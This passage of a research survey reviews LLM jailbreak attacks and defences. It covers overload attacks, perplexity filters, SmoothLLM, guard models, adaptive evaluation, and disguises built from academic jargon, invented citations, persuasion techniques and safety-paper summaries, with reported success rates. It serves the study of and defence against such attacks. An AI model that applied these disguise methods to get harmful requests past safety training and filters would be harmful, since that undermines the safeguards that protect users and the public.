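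The signal weakened on harmful requests but changed little on harmless ones as the puzzle reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Over a shorter range of reasoning lengths, the model also paid less attention to the harmful words relative to the puzzle. Disabling six of the components whose attention had shifted weakened the signal more than disabling six random ones did. This shows that refusal depends on those components, but not that the shift in attention makes the attack work. A more direct test would be to restore the attention and see whether the model refuses again.

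Comparing easy filler with hard puzzles of the same length would also help distinguish dilution from overload. The two should work about equally well if harmless text merely dilutes the signal, but the puzzles should work much better if the model runs short of capacity.

### Overloading models with images

*Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure overload inside a model. The attack targets vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, by spreading harmful requests across complicated combinations of the two. Its average success rate was 88.6% on five open models and 84.0% on three commercial ones.

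Before building the attack, they compared simple and complex versions of harmful requests. Models refused the complex versions less often, and they were less certain even when they did refuse. The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the first token of the reply,

$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w)\log p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of each possible token. Suppose a model can begin only with "I", as in "I'm sorry", or "To", as in "To do this". If it gives "I" a probability of 99%, the entropy is about 0.06 (using natural logarithms). At 60%, it is about 0.67. The model is still more likely to refuse than not, but only just.

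Zhang and colleagues also blocked the flow of information from parts of the image to the text and measured how much the probability of the refusal token fell. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the blocked information contributed a quarter of the original probability. Image information contributed more to refusals of the complex prompts. As the researchers searched for more effective versions of the attack, entropy, success rate and this contribution tended to rise together.

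They take the pattern as evidence of overload, but a more ordinary explanation is possible. The complex images had harmful words written in a region that was blank in the simple ones, and a model that refuses because of those words will depend more on that region. The measurement shows which part of the image the refusal depended on, not whether the model had too much to process. Entropy is also ambiguous, since a model may be unsure how to begin because the task is unfamiliar.

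Besides visual clutter, the attack also included role-play and demands about the format of the answer, both of which can create competing objectives, and it combined two prompts for each request. When Zhang and colleagues removed the repeated layout that was meant to multiply the visual load, success rates on the five open models fell by only 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points. A defensive prompt written for text planted in images reduced success rates much more, from 74% to 13% on one set of requests for Qwen3-VL, and from 84% to 40% for InternVL3.5. The defensive prompt lengthened the models' input, so a simple shortage of capacity can't explain why it helped.

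*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) proposes that models spend so much effort deciphering blurry or degraded text that they neglect safety. It reports that safe behaviour returns when the model transcribes the text first and then checks it for harm as a separate step. Overload would explain this result, because the model does one job at a time, but so would mismatched generalisation, because transcription turns an odd image into the sort of plain text that safety training covers.

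*StructBreak* (2026) goes as far as giving load a number. For a diagram with $V$ nodes and $E$ links, its index is

$$C=E\times\log_2 V.$$

A diagram with 8 nodes and 10 links would score 30. The index makes the hypothesis easier to test, because researchers can check whether refusals fail above some value. But it is calculated from the diagram alone, so two diagrams of the same size get the same score even if one is far more familiar to the model.

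### Is there a working memory to overload?

The comparison with human memory has some experimental support. In the N-back task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the one *N* places earlier. In 2-back, the second K in "K, T, K" is a match. People get worse as *N* increases, and *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT did too, with a similar limit.

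The similarity is odd because a language model doesn't need to remember the letters. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) points out that a typical test has 24 letters, far fewer than a model can take in at once, so all of them remain available to it. The paper proposes that the limit lies in attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. On this view, a model looking for the letter two places back also partly picks up the letters next to it.

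*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested that idea on 15 models and found it mostly wrong. When a model missed a true match, the parts of it that mattered most for the task had usually attended to the right letter, and had attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of misses. The models typically erred by reporting a match when the same letter had appeared one place too early or too late. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could nearly always tell these false matches from real ones, which suggests that the model had the information but made little use of it in its decision.

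When Gong intervened directly, sharpening the models' attention hardly helped, but partly erasing the identities of the *other* letters improved performance in 42 of 43 cases, often by a large margin. Qwen2.5-14B did better at 3-back with this erasure than at 2-back without it. The limit therefore comes from other material interfering when the model makes its decision, rather than from limited storage capacity. The weaker models that answered questions about cake may have had a similar problem, in which an example elsewhere in the prompt displaced the actual question.

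"Working memory" is thus more than a loose metaphor, since psychologists have also proposed that interference limits human memory. But the interference finding gives little support to the version of the hypothesis in which extra tasks use up a fixed supply. It is also hard to reconcile with refusal dilution, which attributes the failure to attention drifting away from the harmful words. Gong studied letters and models with at most 14 billion parameters, so refusals in larger models may well fail differently. Researchers could test this with the same method, by erasing the content of the added tasks inside the model, leaving the harmful request intact, and checking whether the refusals come back.

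## The first defences and their assumptions, 2023 to 2024

Most defences published in late 2023 targeted gibberish rather than jargon or overload. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues had released Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for a short string to add to a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The strings look like jumbled word fragments and punctuation. GCG needs access to a model's internals, but strings it found on open models often worked on ChatGPT too. Anyone with enough computing power could generate new strings, so blocking the known ones was not enough.

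Defenders therefore looked for properties that all such strings shared. Scholarly prose lacks most of those properties, so a defence could do very well in its original tests and still miss a request written in jargon.

### Perplexity filters

Gibberish is hard to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how badly the model predicted a whole text. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the formula

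$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right].$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log probability per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options at every step. If it gives every token a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold.

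Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, an older open model, to measure the perplexity of more than 1,400 prompts they had made with GCG. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones and ones that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are fairly long, so the researchers trained a classifier on length as well as perplexity. It caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in their test, but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand, which had perplexity similar to ordinary text.

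Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a similar filter with five small open models. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in AdvBench, because the filter was meant only to catch the adversarial strings and the model was supposed to refuse the plain requests. At most 1% of the GCG prompts got past the filter.

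They also tried a windowed filter, which scores ten tokens at a time and blocks the prompt if any window scores too high. This might help when a prompt mixes fluent text with gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 80 fluent tokens with a probability of 0.25 each and 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 0.001 each. Its overall perplexity is only about 12 because the fluent text brings down the average, much as innocent words brought down a spam score. A window entirely within the gibberish still scores 1,000.

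Both filters also blocked harmless prompts, with the plain filter rejecting about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to another defence instead.

Neither filter is likely to flag much scholarly prose. Such prose may be rare in conversations with chatbots, but models are trained on a great deal of it, and its grammar and stock phrases make the next word fairly easy to predict. An occasional obscure term makes little difference. If nine tokens in a ten-token window have a probability of 0.25 and one has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is about 7, compared with 4 if all ten were at 0.25.

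Perplexity is also a poor measure of a text's meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2. "This film is good" scored about 137, and "This film is bad" scored 237 although it means the opposite, while "This film is goodd" scored 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block only the misspelled sentence.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public collection of attacks and defences, tested the perplexity filter against different kinds of attack. In one of these, PAIR, a language model rewrites a request in fluent English until another model answers it. With the filter in place, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests to the open model Vicuna, and PAIR on 69%. Without any defence, the rates were 80% and 69%, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), so the filter did nothing to stop PAIR. Vicuna was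 unusually easy to jailbreak. PAIR never succeeded on Llama 2 with the filter in place, but that was probably because of Llama 2's own safety training.

Attackers also learned to write prompts that pass perplexity filters. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for new attacks. These filters probably remain useful against encodings such as Base64, which Alon and Kamfonas suggested testing, but they also give attackers a reason to disguise requests in fluent text instead.

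### Paraphrasing the prompt

Jain and colleagues also tried having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it. They hoped the paraphrase would keep the request but drop the string, which has no meaning to preserve. The table shows how often three models complied.

| Model | Plain request | With GCG string | With string, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
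| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing cancelled almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request even without the attack. Alpaca still answered paraphrased attacks slightly less often than plain requests, because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and Alpaca received the refusal instead. An attacker would therefore have to get past the safety training of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the target model.

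Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. One reason may be that GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

A milder version kept the same words but split them into unusual tokens, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". At the best setting, this cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests only when the text was tokenised normally, which would be a minor example of mismatched generalisation.

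Paraphrasing is more promising against jargon than perplexity filtering because it can change the register, though whether it does depends on the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase, not for plain English, so a faithful paraphrase of the scholarly egg question could easily be just as scholarly. The paraphraser also has to understand the request well enough to restate it. Later defences instead ask a model to work out what the user actually wants.

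### SmoothLLM

GCG strings are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that replacing 10% of the characters in a string cut its success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. They built a defence on this fragility, with four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change a percentage $q$ of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Send every copy to the model.
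3. Have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies that agrees with the majority.

Changing the characters of a single copy might miss the important part of the string. The vote makes that less of a problem, because the attack has to survive in more than half of the copies. If each copy independently has a probability $\alpha$ of defeating the attack, the whole defence succeeds with probability

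$$\sum_{k=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^{k}(1-\alpha)^{N-k}.$$

If each of five altered copies has a 90% chance of defeating a GCG string, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single copy.

The same arithmetic works against the defender if the disguise is sturdy. Here is part of the scholarly egg question with a tenth of its characters replaced:

`Whaq duratiPn of immZrsion in wat7r at 100 °C sufficks to coag!late thm albuxen`

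The question is still clear in the altered prompt, even though the text looks garbled. A GCG string works only if particular characters stay in place, whereas a change of register runs through the whole prompt and still works after the alterations. If each altered copy had only a 20% chance of stopping such an attack, the attack would win a five-copy majority vote 94% of the time. It would succeed 80% of the time against a single altered copy, so voting would weaken the defence.

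Robey and colleagues also proved that SmoothLLM stops an attack with a calculable probability, but the proof assumes that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change. That assumption is unlikely to hold for an attack disguised in fluent prose.

The experiments mostly fit this account. With the right settings, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies cut it from 98% to 14% on Vicuna. SmoothLLM roughly halved the success rate of PAIR's fluent prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4.

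Halving PAIR's success rate is still better than the example above would suggest, and on GPT-3.5 SmoothLLM reduced it by a factor of 29. Across four models, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. Perhaps the errors it introduces confuse the model enough that it gives a useless answer or becomes more cautious. Whatever the reason, fluent prompts are also somewhat fragile, and the difference between "fragile" and "sturdy" prompts is one of degree.

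SmoothLLM has two main drawbacks. Using ten copies of a prompt requires ten times as many queries to the model, plus the judging, and damaged prompts lead to worse answers. On PIQA, a test of common sense about the physical world, changing 5% of the characters reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. At higher levels of damage, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a successful jailbreak.

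The paper suggested paraphrasing the copies instead of corrupting their characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) did this, rewriting each copy with the aim of preserving its meaning and then combining the results. It reported a better balance between safety and ordinary performance than earlier defences on three models and three attacks. Paraphrasing can remove a disguise that spans the whole text, which random typos can't, but it depends on the rewriting model understanding the disguised text.

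### Moderation services and guard models

The defences above look for signs of an attack. A moderation service instead labels the content of a text, so in principle it works whether or not the text is fluent. But it can catch only the kinds of content it looks for, and early services looked mostly for content that causes trouble on social media.

Perspective scores toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. It defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people are likely to leave the discussion. A polite request for help with a serious crime may fit none of these categories. Perspective could therefore correctly give it a low score, which wouldn't help a chatbot's developer catch the request.

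OpenAI designed its moderation service with language models in mind. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The violence category covers threats, support for violence and graphic descriptions, but not technical advice that someone could use to do harm. OpenAI added categories for advice on wrongdoing only in September 2024. Its announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, gave "how to shoplift" as an example of what the service would now detect.

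Even for the categories it did cover, a few words could be enough to trigger the service. Markov and colleagues took training examples and deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the classifier's score stayed at 0.8 or above. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the surviving tokens were unsafe, which they took as a sign that the classifier had learned the right features. The result also suggests that a writer may remove most of the evidence by replacing the alarming words with polite technical ones. But the experiment shows only that a few words are sufficient for a high score. The classifier might still have recognised the full text without them.

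Conversations with chatbots also differ in style from social media posts. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real messages to an open-source chatbot and found that classifiers trained on existing toxicity data did poorly on them.

In December 2023, Meta released a different kind of safeguard, a guard model called Llama Guard. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained Llama 2 7B on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Their six categories included criminal planning, illegal weapons and controlled substances. The model receives the category definitions along with the conversation, so a developer can change the policy by editing the definitions.

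Inan and colleagues used their own test data to compare Llama Guard with the two older services. The scores below are for prompts and run from 0 to 1. A high score means the classifier catches most unsafe prompts with few false alarms.

| Category | Llama Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Sexual content | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Criminal planning | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
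| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Controlled substances | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Self-harm | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

Scores on this measure depend on how common each category is. Based on the makeup of the full dataset, random guessing would have scored roughly 0.02 on weapons and 0.07 on drugs, so the older services, which had no category for either subject, did barely better than chance.

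The comparison favours Llama Guard, which was trained on data from the same source as the test set, with the same labels. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored 0.86 and Llama Guard 0.85. On ToxicChat, which none of the three had trained on, Llama Guard led with 0.63, against 0.59 for OpenAI's service and 0.53 for Perspective. Llama Guard's advantage in the table therefore comes largely from having learned the categories used to label the test set.

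A classifier with the right categories can still miss a disguised example. Llama Guard's training prompts came from people testing an Anthropic chatbot, and presumably few of them wrote like academics. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard's judgement is limited by what it learned in training, that its fine-tuning data was all in English, and that prompts may be able to manipulate it. A 7-billion-parameter guard may also fail to follow a technical passage that a much larger chatbot understands, which is the problem Wei and colleagues had in mind when they called for safety-capability parity.

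*JailbreakBench* offers some evidence that checking a prompt's content helps against fluent attacks. A well-known human-written jailbreak succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna with a perplexity filter, but only 1% with Erase-and-Check, a defence that deletes parts of the prompt and has Llama Guard check what is left. However, that jailbreak used a fixed cover story and left the harmful request in plain English. Dense academic prose was harder for the older services to catch. *InfoFlood* found that OpenAI's service cut its attack's success by only 2 to 4 percentage points and Perspective did not cut it at all, while SmoothLLM cut it by 28 to 40 points.

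Checking the model's reply avoids part of the problem, because a useful answer has to contain the harmful information in some readable form, however the request was disguised. Llama Guard scored about as well on replies (0.95) as on prompts, and OpenAI now lets developers request moderation scores for generated responses too. But a scholarly question may get a scholarly reply, so the output classifier still has to understand jargon.

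### Adaptive evaluation

Jain's and Robey's teams both knew that attackers might adapt to their defences, and both tried to test for this. Jain and colleagues changed GCG to search for strings that both worked and had low perplexity. The modified attack could usually get past the plain filter, but only about 20% of its attempts passed the windowed one, and pushing perplexity lower made the attack ineffective. Shorter strings did somewhat better. Jain's team also defeated paraphrasing by finding a prompt that made a paraphraser reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly, although this required access to the paraphraser's internals.

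Robey and colleagues couldn't apply GCG directly to SmoothLLM, because the random changes and the vote block the calculations GCG relies on. They attacked a simplified stand-in instead and tried the resulting strings on the real defence. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings.

These were reasonable tests of whether GCG could be improved, but they didn't test whether an attacker could get through by giving up on GCG and writing in English. Jain and colleagues noted that a truly adaptive attacker would probably switch to another kind of alteration. Their results also depended on the weakness of automatic text search, which they said might or might not change soon. That hardly matters for jargon, since a person or another chatbot can write fluent prose without such a search.

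In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority of the 12 were near zero. Defences that did extremely well on public sets of known attacks were often among the easiest to break.

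Most of the 12 defences guarded against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes for a user. They didn't include perplexity filters, SmoothLLM or Llama Guard. Only two were tested against jailbreaks. A defensive prompt failed at least 96% of the time, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed every time. So the study isn't direct evidence about jargon, but its findings are relevant because the defences failed for a reason that also applies to jargon. Their developers had tested or trained them on a fixed set of attacks, and real attackers can use others.

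Jain and colleagues had seen a version of this when they continued training Alpaca on a mixture that included human-written harmful requests. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but adding a GCG string brought it back to 95%.

The two papers disagree about how much a defence should assume attackers know. Jain and colleagues thought that resisting someone with full access was too strict a requirement for many uses, noting that Apple's Face ID gets much of its security from keeping its model secret. They also thought a defence was worth having if it made attacks require much more computing power. Nasr and colleagues follow the convention in computer security and assume that attackers know how the system works and have plenty of computing power. Their results give some support to the stricter standard, because the people they recruited to attack the defences succeeded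 in every scenario, even with limited information. But more than 500 people took part, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, so the results show that attacks exist but don't show that a typical user would find them.

Passing an adaptive test shows only that the attackers who tried couldn't break the defence with the time and money they had, not that it is secure. A 2% attack success rate after a determined effort is therefore much stronger evidence of security than 0% on a list of old prompts.

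Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Three of the four detectors they tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so detectors strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many more harmless messages. A filter strict enough to stop jargon would have the same problem, because most people who send a chatbot dense technical prose are asking about their work.

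## Scientific language and citations as a disguise, 2024 to 2025

The designers of perplexity filters and SmoothLLM expected attacks to look strange. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to persuade models with messages that read like polite emails. They wrote that earlier attackers had treated a model either as an algorithm to confuse with odd text or as an instruction-follower to trick with role-play.

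They compiled 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, marketing and communication. These included logical appeals, expert endorsement, flattery, time pressure and threats. The egg question that cited the National Breakfast Council used one of them, an appeal to authority. "My grandmother boiled me an egg every Sunday, and I never learned how" would be an emotional appeal.

They first tested all 40 techniques on GPT-3.5, using 42 harmful requests in 14 categories and rewriting each request 20 times with each technique. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 blocked all the original requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats were generally less effective. The best technique varied by category, so a developer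 couldn't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

A second test used 50 requests from AdvBench. The researchers went through all 40 persuasion techniques for each request, stopping if one worked, and called each pass a trial. Within three trials, they succeeded on 68% of requests with Llama 2 7B, 86% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4, but on none with two early Claude models. With about the same number of prompts, PAIR succeeded on 30%, 42% and 54% with the first three models. Within ten trials, persuasion succeeded on at least 92% of requests with each of those three.

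Three trials allow up to 120 prompts per request. Even if each prompt had only a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time, so the Llama 2 result is compatible with persuasion that nearly always fails. The comparison with PAIR is fair, but repeating the plain request 120 times would also be a useful baseline. Some rewrites also softened the request. One printed example asks only for a high-level description, which a model might have given without the emotional appeal.

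The defences from 2023 worked about as well as one would expect from their assumptions. SmoothLLM's random character changes left the attack's ten-trial success rate on Llama 2 at 92% and lowered GPT-4's only from 92% to between 80% and 86%. Paraphrasing cut the rates to 34% on Llama 2 and 60% on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues did not test perplexity filters, because their prompts were fluent.

### References to papers and code

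Later in 2024, in *The Dark Side of Trust*, Yang, Tang and colleagues tested whether the type of source a prompt cites affects how often models comply. They attached invented references of different types to harmful requests from AdvBench. Models complied more often when the prompt cited an academic paper or a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub than when it cited a blog or a news article. The most effective type of source also depended on the subject, and GitHub references worked particularly well for malware.

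They propose that models learn where each kind of information usually appears. They searched six kinds of openly available training data for keywords related to ten types of harm and found that the topics were spread unevenly across them. This is fairly weak evidence, since keywords also match articles about preventing the harm, and a correlation between the two patterns doesn't show that one causes the other.

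The references could also differ in more than their source. In one printed pair, the invented paper's title describes a comprehensive guide, while the invented social media post only announces a report. A model might give instructions more readily in response to the first, even if it gave no weight to academic authority.

The full attack chose a source type to suit each request and had three attempts. It succeeded on 76% of requests with Llama 2, 97% with GPT-3.5 and 83% with GPT-4. The average across these three models and Claude 3 Haiku was 66%, which implies a rate of no more than about 10% on Claude. Yang and colleagues compare this average with 61% for Zeng's method, but their figures for that method are identical to Zeng's published ones, which came from a different judge and earlier Claude models. The five-point lead therefore means little. It is more impressive that the attack got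 similar results with three attempts instead of the 120 used by Zeng's method.

Llama Guard 3, the study's judge, may have counted too many replies as successes. The study's example of a success mostly lists the topics that such a paper would cover, which isn't much use to anyone.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that a reference works as if the attacker had supplied the whole document. To test this on one dangerous subject, they compared the model's probabilities for each word of its reply, with and without a reference, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

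$$D(P\parallel Q)=\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are two sets of probabilities for the next word, and $D$ is 0 if they are identical. Suppose a reply can begin only with "The" or "Sorry". If a model gives "The" a 90% chance with a reference and 10% without one, the divergence is about 1.76 (using natural logarithms). If the model also gives "The" a 90% chance with the full document instead of the reference, the divergence between those two cases is 0.

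The probabilities with a reference were indeed close to those with a document, and both differed from those with neither. But the cited papers were invented, so the researchers had the target model write the documents by expanding on the references. It is therefore unsurprising that the two produced similar replies. The result fits an explanation based on context at least as well as one based on authority.

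### Checking the reference

A perplexity filter had almost no effect, lowering the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 45% to 44% and leaving it unchanged on Llama 2. OpenAI's moderation service blocked about a quarter of the successful attacks. A defence that repeatedly deletes random parts of the prompt and looks for refusals cut the success rate from 76% to 29% on Llama 2, but only from 97% to 83% on GPT-3.5.

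Yang and colleagues proposed adding one of two instructions to the system prompt. The first told the model to verify any reference and say so if it couldn't, and the second told it to check the reference material for harm. The table shows the share of attacks each instruction stopped.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Verify references | Check for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 64% | 86% |
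| Vicuna | 0% | 11% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 53% | 99% |
| Average | 11% | 52% | 74% |

Telling the model to check for harm worked better than telling it to check the source on every model tested. Neither instruction helped Vicuna much, presumably because an instruction to look for harm works only if the model has the ability and training to act on it. The evaluation gives no false-positive rate, which matters most for the instruction to check the source. In the example reply, the model says it can't access external sources, which would also be true if a student asked about a sound paper published last week. The evaluation also didn't test attacks adapted to either instruction.

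### Social science as a reason to stereotype

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025) started from real papers, whereas the references in Yang's attack were fake. Some psychologists have argued that stereotypes have benefits, such as letting people process information faster. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4o write one-sided summaries that made such papers appear to recommend stereotyping. They then gave a model the summary, asked it to respond in a stereotyped way and had it continue conversations that began with a neutral sentence.

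GPT-4 scored each reply for bias from 0 (neutral) to 4 (strong, explicit or derogatory stereotypes). Its scores agreed well with human scores on a sample of 100 replies (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Without the papers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both scored 0. A well-known role-play jailbreak raised GPT-4o's score only to 0.22. The table shows the average scores with the real papers and with papers that a model had made up.

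| Model | Real papers, misread | Invented papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.59 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.70 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.31 | 2.17 |
| Command R+ | 2.30 | 2.52 |
| Gemini | 3.26 | refused to invent papers |

Invented research worked about as well as real research, so an attacker wouldn't need to find suitable papers. The figure of 2.56 for GPT-4o looks like a mistake, because its scores for gender, race, religion and profession average 2.25. That average is still higher than 1.71.

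Ge and colleagues conclude that stronger models resist better, citing GPT-4's low score, but their second set of conversations doesn't support this. On that set, with real papers, GPT-4 scored 1.75 and GPT-4o 1.42. Llama 3.1 70B scored 2.35 with real papers and only 0.26 with invented ones, so the results depend a good deal on the conversations and the summaries.

Claude and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, refused to summarise the papers or to invent any. This stopped the attack as designed, but it doesn't show how either model would have responded to a summary from somewhere else. An attacker could easily have a different model write one.

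The method could also elicit toxic language. When the invented papers praised it, GPT-4o's replies averaged 0.58 on Perspective's toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, while GPT-4's averaged 0.04. Bias grew over longer conversations, as each biased reply was added to the context for the next.

### What names, venues and simpler words changed

Ge and colleagues then altered the summaries one feature at a time. Removing the authors' names, or the journals and conferences where the papers appeared, lowered GPT-4o's bias and produced more scores of 0. The same changes made little difference to GPT-4o mini, perhaps because the argument alone was enough to bias it.

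The third change was to rewrite the summary so that a schoolchild could understand it. GPT-4o's bias went up slightly, although this change should have weakened the attack if scientific language were what got past the model's training.

The prompt openly asked for stereotyped replies and offered science as a reason to give them, so the scientific language wasn't really a disguise, despite the paper's title. This is closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalisation, since the model didn't have to misunderstand or overlook the request.

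That may also explain why the added defences did poorly. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered GPT-4o's bias from 1.71 to 1.01, but raised it from 2.59 to 2.74 on GPT-4o mini and from 2.30 to 2.63 on Llama 3.1 405B. A good paraphrase keeps the argument and may even make it clearer, as the simplified summaries did. Splitting the text into unusual tokens lowered GPT-4o's bias only to 1.63 and slightly raised it on the other two models. The smallest of these increases could easily be noise.

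Ge and colleagues suggest checking the claims in prompts against outside sources. A tool that only confirmed that a paper existed would catch invented research but miss incomplete summaries of real papers. To detect the omissions, it would have to compare each summary with the paper.

### Safety papers as cover

In *Paper Summary Attack* (July 2025), Lin, Xu and colleagues summarised ten research papers from each of six fields and placed a harmful question inside each summary. The table shows how often four models' answers received the highest harm score.

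| Field | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% | 0% |
| Chemistry | 25.6% | 32.4% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Psychology | 18.9% | 47.2% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Biology | 16.8% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Geography | 14.1% | 62.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Safety of language models | 28.0% | 72.9% | 52.5% | 25.8% |

Authority alone can't explain these differences, since a physics paper isn't seven times as authoritative as a biology paper. Technical vocabulary alone can't explain them either, since all six fields use it. Papers on language model safety worked best on every model, possibly because they often include harmful requests as examples. With only ten papers per field, one or two unusual papers could account for some of the other gaps.

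Lin and colleagues then compared papers about attacking language models with papers about defending them. They used 100 harmful questions and up to six papers for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 97% of the questions when they were placed in summaries of defence papers and none when they were placed in summaries of attack papers. Llama 3.1 8B also answered more with defence papers (100%) than with attack papers (31%), while GPT-4o answered fewer with defence papers (43%) than with attack papers (92%). DeepSeek-R1 answered nearly all the questions with either kind of paper.

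They also swapped the labels, telling the model that a summary of an attack paper came from a defence paper, or the reverse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the "defence" label markedly raised the success rate of attack papers, and the "attack" label lowered that of defence papers. The rest of the text stayed the same, so its vocabulary and academic format can't explain the change. The change seems to come from the purpose that the context gives the request.

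Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that the model had recognised the harm. Earlier work had found that words of refusal such as "Sorry" begin to form in a model's middle layers when it reads a harmful request, and words such as "Sure" when it reads a harmless one. When the model read their attack, the leading words in those layers were all positive or neutral. This suggests that the surrounding paper kept the model from classing the request as harmful, rather than persuading it to answer despite the harm. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they need a more detailed analysis of how this works.

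Llama Guard had a similar weakness. When it was used to filter the prompts, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 92% to 44% for attack papers, but only from 43% to 42% for defence papers. Both kinds of prompt contained the harmful question, so the filter was apparently responding partly to the alarming material around it.

### Persuasion with matched controls

Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose principles of influence inspired Ge's experiment, later helped test them on chatbots. He and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reported the preliminary results. When a prompt used one of seven principles, the model complied with objectionable requests about 72% of the time, up from about 33% without them.

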